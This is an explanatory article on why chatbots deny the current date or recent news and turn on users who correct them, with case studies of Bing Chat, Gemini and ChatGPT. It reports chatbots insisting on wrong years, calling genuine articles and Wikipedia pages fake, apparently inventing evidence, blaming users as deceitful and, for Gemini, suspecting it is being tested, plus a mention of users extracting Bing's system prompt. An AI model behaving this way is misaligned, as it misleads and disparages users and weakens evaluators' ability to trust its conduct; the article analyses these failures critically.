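# Why chatbots dispute the current date and other checkable facts, and turn on the users who correct them

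## How a chatbot knows, or fails to know, what day it is

A user asks a chatbot about something that happened last week. The chatbot treats last year as the current year, so it replies that the event hasn't happened yet. When the user gives the correct date and pastes in a news story, the chatbot calls the story fake and says the user should stop playing games.

Conversations roughly like this have drawn public attention since February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat argued with a user about whether an *Avatar* film had come out yet. Chatbots from Google and OpenAI have since had similar exchanges. A chatbot learns from text that its developer collected months or years ago, so its information is out of date from the start. This explains its first wrong answer. The harder part is explaining why it gives another after the user has supplied the right date.

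A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Post-training then uses sample conversations and graded answers to turn the model into an assistant with set manners and habits. After that, the numbers that store what the model has learned stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that major updates are rare because adding material to a finished model is often impractical and can damage what the model already does well.

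A language model has no built-in clock. It computes when a request arrives, using only its stored knowledge (what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up) and its context (everything it can read while answering). The context begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the product's operator places before the conversation and that users do not normally see. The conversation so far and any search results follow. Today's date can therefore reach an answer from four places: stored knowledge, the system prompt, a search tool, or the user.

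### Stored knowledge and the training cutoff

A model that isn't told the date can only guess the year from the age of its training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year without giving them a date. The post-trained models named a year within one year of the end of their post-training data. Such a guess is right for a while, then wrong for as long as the model stays in use.

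The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing or, more often, almost nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for one of Anthropic's Claude models, distinguishes this cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff, while its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The data includes some material from the five months between, but too little for the model to be reliable about them.

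Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, looked for these boundaries by questioning the models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the event, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and searched the scores for sudden drops. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged about 1.7 for events until late 2024, then dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in stages: 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's declared cutoff for the model was January 2025, so by this measure its knowledge began to thin out almost two years earlier. Some of that decline may reflect reluctance to answer, since the model also declined far more questions in the middle period, but many of the models tested showed a similar pattern of several partial cutoffs.

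A user can't find a model's training cutoff by asking it, either. Grok-4 gave late 2023 as its cutoff, a year too early. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, whereas OpenAI states July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023. A model has no direct access to its cutoff or to today's date, and it generates both answers from the same old training text.

Most outdated answers cause no argument because nobody notices they are outdated. The Lodz team asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model answered without hedging from older, looser American thresholds, although the European Union had adopted that figure as its limit in February 2024.

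### How far behind a model in service is

The dates that matter are a model's knowledge cutoff, its release, and the day someone uses it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the fact sheet for a model Google released in September 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. On 23 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the model was still the default in CodeMender, a Google tool for finding and fixing software flaws. Anyone who used CodeMender that day without choosing another model got one whose knowledge was about eight months out of date, and possibly about twenty-two months out of date on some subjects.

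Other models in service have somewhat later training cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models. Training data that reaches into 2026 will often be enough for a model to get the year right in December 2026, but not from 1 January 2027, when the models will still be in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* says that model, which has a January 2026 cutoff, will stay available until at least 9 June 2027, more than sixteen months after its data ends.

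### The date in the system prompt

The usual remedy is to write the date into the system prompt, and the big consumer apps do this without telling the user. Anthropic's template from July 2024 opens with the assistant's name and then "The current date is", followed by a slot that the software fills in. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the web and mobile apps supply the date this way at the start of every conversation.

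It adds that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the model. Developers who use the API have to supply the date themselves, and many do not think of it. *Temporal Context Injection* (2026), a guide for engineers, treats this omission as a class of bug that chat apps have made easy to forget. On Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a programmer whose application had to tell "next week" from "yesterday" asked whether Gemini received a timestamp automatically. Another user thought it did not, and had found that Gemini models gave the wrong weekday for many dates in the current year.

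*Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (June 2025) tested Gemini and found the same problem. When asked for the date through Google's developer site and through a short Python script, Gemini replied that it had no built-in clock and added, "I simply don't know what the current date is." Once the script supplied the current time, Gemini gave the right date.

A date in the system prompt can also be wrong, and the model will usually repeat it. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave a small open model system prompts that set the current year anywhere between 1900 and 2250. A version trained on such prompts during post-training named the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time, and a version without that training did so about half the time. Nearly all of those years were false. Errors in real use have more ordinary causes. *Temporal Context Injection* warns of servers in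 different time zones, and a date that the software inserts only at the start of a conversation becomes wrong if the conversation continues past midnight.

Operators sometimes add news to the prompt as well as the date. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to the passage, these events fall after the cutoff, and Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and should confirm them, not deny them. Anthropic had already met this problem with Claude 4.6. Willison reports that its prompt had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. He attributes the denial to the cutoff combined with what the model had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. That can't fully explain it, since Anthropic's help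 page lists the training data of both 4.6 models as running to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Presumably the more plentiful older material outweighed the newer. Anthropic dropped the sentence about Trump for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026.

Outsiders often can't tell what a system prompt contained. According to the November 2026 text of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search turned on. When someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot insisting on the wrong year, readers generally can't tell whether the model was given the right date and overrode it, or was never given it.

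### Search and the user

A search tool can bring in pages from after the cutoff, many with dates on them, but only if the tool is available and the model uses it. A developer may not have connected one, and Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search. Pęzik and colleagues point out that even with search available, a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. Being wrong about the date also makes a model less likely to search, because a model that assumes it is 2025 has little reason to look up what happened in 2025.

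The remaining source is the user, who can type the date, paste an article or upload a screenshot. The model receives all of this as context and has no clock of its own to check it against. Users sometimes give false dates, by mistake, for a piece of fiction or to see how the model responds, and van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker triggers hidden behaviour in a model by manipulating the current year. Some caution about a date from a user is therefore defensible. A model that accepted every date would show the opposite failure to stubbornness, sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's view without good reason.

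Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text the model writes while working towards its answer. Some apps show users a summary of it. In a date dispute, the trace can show the model weighing the user's evidence against its stored knowledge, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### When being wrong becomes defensive

Language models are normally out of date and say false things as a result. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the date of George Foreman's death, replies that the boxer is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died in March of that year, but the reply is a reasonable inference for a model whose data ends earlier.

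How often a model declines to answer depends a good deal on its post-training. The Lodz prompt instructed every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't have the answer. On events after their last measured cutoffs, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 32 per cent and the small Gemma 3 4B 13 per cent.

It is also reasonable for a chatbot to ask for proof, even if the user is right and finds the question tiresome. It might reply, "My information ends in April 2024, so I can't confirm that; do you have a source?" According to PromptHub's copy of Claude's 2024 prompt, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet SP*, Anthropic instructed Claude never to suggest that news a user brings up from after the cutoff is unverified, a rumour or inaccurate, since Claude "can't know either way", and to let the user know this.

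Defensive behaviour means holding to an error after correction while discrediting the evidence or the person who offers it. It goes in three steps:

1. The model repeats the error. Told that the year is 2026, it answers again that the year is 2025.
2. It discredits the evidence. The article is a fabrication, or the clock on the user's phone is set wrong.
3. It blames the person, who is confused, or lying, or acting in bad faith.

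A conversation can stop after any step, or jump from the first to the third. A model that only repeats its claim is being stubborn, and it becomes defensive when it attacks the evidence or the user. At the second step, when the model questions the evidence, its wording usually shows whether it is expressing honest doubt. "I can't verify this article" leaves the matter open, while "This article is fake" is a claim the model can't know to be true, because it has no clock and its knowledge ends before the article's date. Its later replies also help to distinguish the two, since a model that sincerely asked for proof changes its answer when it gets good proof.

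## Bing Chat and the Avatar release date, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The company let people in gradually from a waiting list, and within a week some of them were posting screenshots of hostile replies. The best known of these conversations is an argument about whether *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released in December 2022, was showing in cinemas. Bing could search the web for events after its training cutoff.

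### The exchange

Willison (2023), in *Bing*, gives the fullest transcript, and two news reports fill gaps in it. Together, the three sources contain thirteen turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply. The conversation may have had a few more, since Willison presents the transcript as highlights.

On 12 February 2023 a user asked Bing where *Avatar* was showing that day. Pringle (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* that the user was looking for a cinema in Blackpool, England. Bing assumed the user meant the first *Avatar*, from 2009. When the user named the sequel, Bing replied that it wasn't showing because it hadn't come out yet, and gave its release date as 16 December 2022.

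The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly answered that it was 12 February 2023. The user then wrote that the film must already be out, a message that appears in Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023) but not in Willison's transcript. Bing replied that the release was still in the future: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It had both dates right but compared them incorrectly. In this reply, Bing repeated its error after a correction, which is the first step of defensive behaviour.

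On the fifth turn the user asked how 2022 could be in the future if it was now 2023. Bing agreed that it couldn't be, but then said that the year was 2022. It apologised for its earlier answer, said it had meant 12 February 2022, and told the user that they would have to wait about ten months for the film.

The user insisted that it was 2023. Bing repeated that it was 2022 and said the user might be "confused or mistaken". This was a mild form of the third step, blaming the person, and it came before the second. In the same reply, Bing told the user to check the date on a device. When the user reported that their phone showed 2023, Bing took the second step and discredited the evidence. It suggested that the phone might be malfunctioning, that the user might have changed the time zone by accident, or that a virus might be interfering with the date. A wrong time zone shifts a clock by about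 a day at most, so it could not account for a year. Bing did not change its answer, even though it had proposed the check itself.

The user then argued that Bing was wrong because it was new. Bing replied that it had existed since 2009, which is true of the search engine but not of the chatbot. It said it had access to the web, the news and a calendar, and offered to show evidence that the year was 2022, but the transcript contains none.

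From the ninth turn on, the replies were mostly about the user. Bing said the user was the one who was wrong and complained of wasted time. When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, it answered that it sounded assertive and that the user was being unreasonable and stubborn. The user then offered to give reasons for the date but typed 2022 instead of 2023, apparently by mistake. Although Bing itself had said the year was 2022, it refused to hear the reasons and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Its replies seem to have depended very little by then on which year the user was arguing for. When the user said they had always meant well, Bing accused them of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy it.

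The user asked what would help Bing to believe them. Bing replied that nothing would, because the user had lost its trust. It told the user to admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", and said it would end the conversation itself if they did none of these. The reply ended with two buttons, one of which would have sent an apology on the user's behalf.

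The buttons were a standard feature of Bing's chat. Users had by then got Bing to reveal its system prompt, and the copy that Willison reprinted included an instruction to follow every reply with suggestions for the user's next message. The model had written an apology as one of these suggestions, and the app displayed it as a button, as it would any other suggestion.

### How the exchange became public

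The user, Curious_Evolver, posted the screenshots on Reddit's Bing forum under the title "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing". Know Your Meme's *Bing Chat / Hi Sydney* dates the post to 12 February, the day of the conversation. On 13 February Jon Uleis shared the exchange on Twitter with a short summary mentioning the virus and the line about not being a good user. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* reports that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known for stopping the WannaCry worm, also noticed the Reddit post. Newspapers and technology sites began covering the exchange on 14 February. The account is based on screenshots. Willison judged them genuine because they matched other reports about Bing and the poster's history looked ordinary, but Business Today would not rule out a fake.

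Uleis summarized the exchange as Bing arguing with a user that the year was 2022, and didn't mention that Bing had first given the year as 2023. Many later accounts left this out too. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports that Bing insisted the film wasn't out "because it was still 2022", and PC Gamer gives the same reason. gHacks' *Bing is broken* goes straight from Bing's claim about the film to its claim that it was February 2022. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 511* attributes the episode to "confusion about dates".

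In the transcript, Bing denied that the film was out while giving the year as 2023. It changed the year to 2022 only after the user had shown that the two claims contradicted each other. This order differs from the simple account, in which the model takes the year to be 2022 because its information is old, and then concludes that a film due in December 2022 is still to come.

### What an old cutoff leaves unexplained

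An old training cutoff may well explain the first mistake. According to the leaked prompt, Bing's internal knowledge ended sometime in 2021, and web searches were supposed to update it. Film studios announce release dates long in advance, so text from 2021 could have given 16 December 2022 as a future date. Bing's phrase "scheduled to be released" fits text of that age. An old web page could have had the same effect, but Willison's transcript, which shows searches in other Bing conversations, shows none during this argument.

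The cutoff doesn't explain why Bing changed the year, because Bing had already written the correct date twice in the conversation. Those replies were part of the context, so the model could have used them when it later gave the wrong date. It's unclear where Bing got the correct date. The copy of the prompt that Willison reprinted includes no date, but it may be incomplete. A commenter on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that a Microsoft manager had said the leaked versions omitted large parts.

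By the fifth turn, Bing had said that the film was not yet out and that the date was 12 February 2023, which could not both be true. It could have resolved the contradiction by dropping its claim about the film. Instead it changed the year, which had been correct, and kept the day and month. Its claims were now consistent, but it was wrong about both the film and the year.

Stored knowledge could still have played some part, since Bing might have given the year as 2022 if it was guessing and its post-training data ended around then. But a fresh guess would not normally keep the day and month of the previous answer. The new date looks more like an edit of the old one, made to fit the claim about the film. Willison read it this way too, writing that Bing had made up the 2022 date "to justify itself".

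It is harder to say why Bing kept its claim about the film and gave up the date. Models may favour answers they have already given, a possibility researchers have since tested in experiments, but Bing had already given both. The claim about the film came first, and it was the one the user was disputing. A single conversation can't show whether either fact mattered.

Two later conversations suggest that Bing's defensiveness did not depend on having the wrong year. In one, described by Business Today, another Reddit user set out to test the *Avatar* error and asked for the date. Bing correctly said 12 February 2023. When the user remarked that Bing had told somebody else otherwise and was now admitting its mistake, Bing denied admitting anything. It replied, "I was right all along," and added that the user was the one who had thought it was 2022 and should update their calendar. Bing couldn't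 see the earlier conversation, so it had no way to check what it had told the other person. Instead of saying so, it made up a mistake and attributed it to the user.

In the other conversation, somebody gave Bing a link to Willison's article about the argument. Bing displayed a notice that it was searching for the page, then called the article a fictional story. It said Willison had invented the conversation and put a fake date on the post. This repeats the second step, this time with Bing's search tool in use. But Bing did not always respond this way. Business Today also reports that the person who had shared the exchange on Twitter soon said the error had been fixed and posted a new screenshot in which Bing apologised for the confusion.

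### Microsoft's explanation

When Fortune showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson did not dispute them. The spokesperson told Pringle that the company expected mistakes during a preview and wanted feedback from users to help find them.

In mid-February, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It reported that 71 per cent of ratings of Bing's answers were positive. But in long chat sessions of "15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company thought most people would never run into the problem with tone, because it took a lot of prompting.

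The *Avatar* exchange fits the point about length poorly because the trouble started early. Bing made its false claim about the film on the second turn, changed the year on the fifth, and was blaming a virus by the seventh, less than halfway to Microsoft's figure. The full exchange had thirteen known turns, which is close to that figure, and could have reached it if a few messages went unpublished.

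The point about tone has a little more support. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", Bing answered that it wasn't wrong and repeated "Trust me on this one". But Bing had already asked the user to trust it three turns earlier. The user's message was also about the sharpest thing they wrote, and it was mild compared with Bing's replies. Nothing the user wrote resembles Bing's accusations of deceit and bad intention.

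Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, offered a related explanation, which Willison (2023) quotes in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. He said that users wrote very rude or strange things over many turns, until the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. This may describe some of the other conversations from that month, but it fits this one poorly, because the user was polite and Bing's replies, though hostile, responded to what the user had just written.

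Parakhin also said that this kind of failure had surprised Microsoft. In posts quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, without any complaints of this type, while the company concentrated on accuracy and security. But Willison points to a public support thread from November 2022 in which a user reported a very similar hostile conversation, and guesses that nobody on the relevant teams saw it.

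In comments carried by NBC DFW, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to Microsoft's account, calling it "disingenuous" to suggest that Bing's failures were only a matter of tone. He said the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could leave users deeply disturbed. The objection also applies to the *Avatar* exchange, because Bing's claim that a film already in cinemas was ten months away would have been false however politely it was made.

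### The limits on session length

By 17 February Microsoft had limited each session to five turns and each user to fifty turns a day. The company said that the vast majority of users found what they were looking for within five turns. After the fifth, Bing would ask the user to start a new topic, and the context had to be cleared "so the model won’t get confused". Willison noted that the chatbot also began declining to continue the conversation if a user tried to discuss Bing itself.

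Under this limit, the *Avatar* exchange would have ended just after Bing changed the year to 2022. The user would not have seen the claim about the virus or the demand for an apology, but would still have left with a wrong answer about the film and a wrong year. The cap could stop an argument from getting worse without correcting the mistake that began it. Clearing the context may also have helped, because a new session would not contain the model's earlier claims.

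Microsoft soon began to loosen the limits. It allowed six turns in a conversation, added a counter showing users how many they had left, and let them choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. On 24 February it raised the daily limit to 100 messages. Parakhin said that a new version of the system prompt, which changed Bing's tone of voice, had to be in place before sessions could get longer. Microsoft eventually allowed 30 turns in a session, twice the length at which it had said problems began.

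## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and argued with it about the year. Gemini 3 had the year wrong from the start, whereas Bing had begun its *Avatar* argument with the correct date and then abandoned it. Bing's user had only typed messages, but Karpathy gave Gemini articles, images and search results, and it rejected all of them.

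### The exchange

Karpathy described the argument in a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a roundup of reactions to the new model. By his account, Gemini rejected his statement that it was 2025 and blamed him almost from the beginning, repeatedly giving reasons why he "must be trying to trick it" or playing an elaborate joke.

He gave it images and articles from what he jokingly called "the future", but it insisted that they were all fake and accused him of using generative AI to fool it. When he showed it real Wikipedia entries, it claimed that a program had generated them and listed the "dead giveaways". When he turned to Google Image Search, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as evidence that AI had made those too.

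Some suspicion was reasonable, since anyone can fake a screenshot of an encyclopedia page. But the Wikipedia entries were real, so the giveaways the model cited can't have been signs of forgery. The model most likely came up with them to support a conclusion it had already reached, much as Bing had blamed a virus for the date on a phone.

Karpathy later realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and had "a shocking realization that I must have been right all along". According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), the model expressed astonishment and apologised for its behaviour. The pages it found can't have differed much from the ones Karpathy had been showing it, so how the model got the pages seems to have mattered more than their content.

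Karpathy found the episode funny. He also found it useful, because he thinks such "unintended moments" give the best sense of what a model is like. The roundup's author also found it funny but worried about what it would mean if such episodes were common. Reports from other users suggest that they were not rare.

### Doubting a correct system prompt

Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version of the model "with a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date or no date, only Karpathy's word contradicted Gemini's training. His exchange therefore can't show how the model responds when the operator supplies the correct date.

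Alice Blair's *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro treated the current date as the future. Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, tried editing a piece with the newly released model. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the reasoning trace, which Google shows in lightly summarised form, described this as an "implied future date", in contrast to a real world of 2023 and 2024. It also described OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, as part of an "imagined future". The model's plan was to treat Blair's nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario" and edit it for flow, clarity and consistency. Its reply contained the suggestions Blair had asked for and, as *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* points out, no hint that it took the newsletter for fiction.

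Blair's trace shows that the model had the right date and overrode it, which a screenshot alone rarely can.

Blair thinks the doubt about dates is part of a wider tendency to suspect tests. Developers often test models on invented documents and situations, so a model that expects a test can explain a date that looks too late as part of the test. Gemini 3 often told Blair that its environment was simulated, with a probability of 99 per cent or more. It would search the web to check, and the results often made it more confident. In one chat, after Blair asked for recent news, it wrote in its trace that Gemini 3 did not exist. Blair guesses that Google did too much reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) on material that resembled tests. This may have raised the model's scores, which would have given Google little reason to notice the side effect.

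Turning on search had helped in Karpathy's case, but it did not always help. In the same roundup, a user called Williawa reports that when working in the code editor Cursor, Gemini doubted that it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of sessions, and sometimes doubted its web search results as well.

### Disbelief behind a correct answer

Three months after the launch, the doubt was still easy to find. For his blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (12 February 2026), Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 Pro a few ordinary questions about current events and opened the reasoning traces.

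The first question was who leads the Department of War, a name the US government had revived for the Department of Defense in September 2025. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. In the trace, however, it had put "news" in quotation marks and written that the search results were "throwing up red flags". The results were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. "That screams alternate reality or satire to me," Gemini wrote. One of the sources it flagged was SpaceForce.mil, an official US military website.

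Kaufman also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, which Vance did in September 2025 after the murder of Kirk, a conservative activist. This time, in its reasoning trace, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated", a counterfactual in which Trump had won, Vance was vice president and Kirk had been assassinated. It inferred that it was being tested on how it handled made-up future events, and took the correct date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. It then planned to answer as if the results described "current reality", adding a disclaimer only if necessary.

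Once the model was treating its situation as a test, the correct date could not serve as evidence against that, because a test set in 2026 would contain the same date. The training cutoff doesn't fully explain the trace. Trump won the election in November 2024, and Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. If the Pro model's data ends at about the same time, it probably included some news, though perhaps not much, of the result described as counterfactual in the trace.

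Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and complained mainly about the time and computation it spent. But good answers make the disbelief easy to miss. Karpathy knew there was a problem because the model argued with him. Someone who asked about Hegseth and didn't open the trace would have seen a polite, correct reply with nothing to correct, even though the model had dismissed its evidence in much the same terms. Date disputes that users post online are therefore a poor guide to how often a model doubts the date, and traces are a better one, though not always accurate.

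The doubt does become visible when a task depends on the date. In January 2026, the forum user raoul (2026) complained in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* about Gemini in AI Studio, Google's website where developers try out its models. The user had uploaded a picture of a log, a program's record of its activity, with a date in 2026. Gemini mistook the date for a bug, tried to fix it, and would not accept the changes the user wanted. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a similar problem in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The model offered to add references to a user's website but made up the links, then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links.

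### The same doubt in Gemini 2.5

The problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer posted an exchange from 3 April 2025. While helping with a script, Gemini 2.5 had remarked in its trace that the dates in the script's output were "far in the future", and that the clock on the user's machine was probably wrong. When the programmer asked about this, Gemini apologised profusely and agreed that April 2025 was not far in the future, but it still had the wrong year, because it said the date was only about a year away.

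The programmer then wrote that today was 3 April 2025. In its trace, Gemini compared this with an "internal clock", which it does not have, and listed a typo as the most likely explanation. The other explanations it listed were that the programmer sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. The list left out the possibility that Gemini's information was a year old. Gemini replied that it was 3 April 2024 and suggested that the computer's clock was a year fast.

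Gemini's tone was friendly, and the trace had included a plan to avoid sounding accusatory. Even so, Gemini repeated its error and discredited the evidence, the first two steps of defensive behaviour. It also seems to have taken the day and month from the conversation and changed only the year, as Bing had done. Android Authority (2025) found a similar mistake in May 2025 in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search. When a user asked whether it was 2025, the feature gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. The site later reported that the answer had changed to the correct year.

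Other people in the forum thread had run into the same problem. One had shared a picture from a security camera, and Gemini had objected to the year. This user played along and eventually convinced the model that it was living in April 2024 and receiving messages from somebody in 2025.

Several participants blamed missing tools, since models in AI Studio had none by default, while the Gemini app could look up the date. But Gemini sometimes held to the old date even with web access. In *Time craziness from the past*, it still called Trump's presidency "speculative" after the user told it the date. It then consulted a time website and reported that the page showed the same 2024 date it had given earlier. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024*, the model wrote that it had checked the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and a time website, and that all three confirmed the date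 as 20 June 2024. It counted its failure to open pages with later dates as further proof. The tool may have returned old copies of these pages, or Gemini may have made up the checks. Either way, the user now had to argue against a claim that websites showed the model's date.

### Google's response

Google does not seem to have replied to Karpathy in public, but its instructions for developers address the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google recommends adding two things to the system prompt: a passage that ends "Remember it is 2026 this year", and a line that gives the model's knowledge cutoff. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns more generally that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data". Its example is a prompt claiming that crabs have never existed. There is good reason for a model to resist that claim, but a model that assumes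 the year is 2024 can mistake real news from 2026 for the same kind of falsehood.

In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The paper calls the trait "date confusion" and defines it as scepticism, in either the model's reasoning trace or its answer, that it really is 2026. To measure it, the team wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and had another model check the responses for doubt.

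The researchers then looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Another model, called the teacher, often writes these answers. They trained several copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, but with answers from different teachers. The prompts came from the fine-tuning of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show date confusion. The copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, doubted the date. The confusion did not persist when the answers came from Olmo's original training set, and the result was similar when the teachers were two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

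All these copies had the same pre-training, and so the same old information about the world. If that information were enough to cause the doubt, every copy should have shown it. Most of the difference between the copies came from the sample answers, so Gemini's disbelief appears to be largely a learned response to dates that look too late.

The date confusion was hard to remove. The team identified the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce the confusion. Using Olmo's answers for the 734 and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the confusion hardly changed. They suggest that the doubt is so consistent with Gemini's other answers that a model trained on those picks it up anyway.

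A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, is also relevant to Blair's guess about reinforcement learning. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The two sets of versions scored very similarly across the tests, including one that measured how often a model noticed it was being evaluated. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning also showed date confusion. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source if an earlier model acquired the habit that way and its outputs were used to fine-tune these models.

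Other companies' models may also doubt the date. In a quick test by a commenter on the Google DeepMind post, Google's open Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did.

DeepMind's results don't show whether Gemini models newer than 3.1 Pro still behave this way. Repeating the test with the same documents might not show it either, because a model whose training data includes part of 2026 may no longer treat a document from early that year as coming from the future. A fair test would need documents from well after the model's training cutoff.

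## ChatGPT's denials of recent events and of a letter count, 2026

Bing and Gemini argued with users about what year it was, but ChatGPT's best-known disputes of 2026 were about events. It denied that US forces had captured the president of Venezuela and that New York had a new mayor, mostly without questioning the date. In another dispute, it miscounted the letters in a word, a mistake unrelated to its training cutoff.

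### Four chatbots on the morning of Maduro's capture

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The fourth chatbot was Perplexity, a search service built on language models that advertises real-time answers.

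ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the question came from a mix-up, likely caused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusion of sanctions or charges with military action. Perplexity said that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that any "sensational claims" the user was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

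Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in passing in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, and Barrett consulted him. Wired reported that Claude first responded that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and corrected itself, and that Gemini confirmed the capture and cited sources.

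The test is a useful comparison because the event was only hours old, so none of the four chatbots could have learned of it in training. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Anthropic lists July or August 2025 for the Claude 4.5 models, the generation then in service. Marcus told Barrett that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past", which is true, but it applies to Claude and Gemini as much as to ChatGPT. Claude is the most informative case because it, like ChatGPT, had no training data on the event, but it described this as a gap in its own knowledge and then looked the event up. Wired asked each chatbot only once, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they do show that a model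 can be out of date without denying the news.

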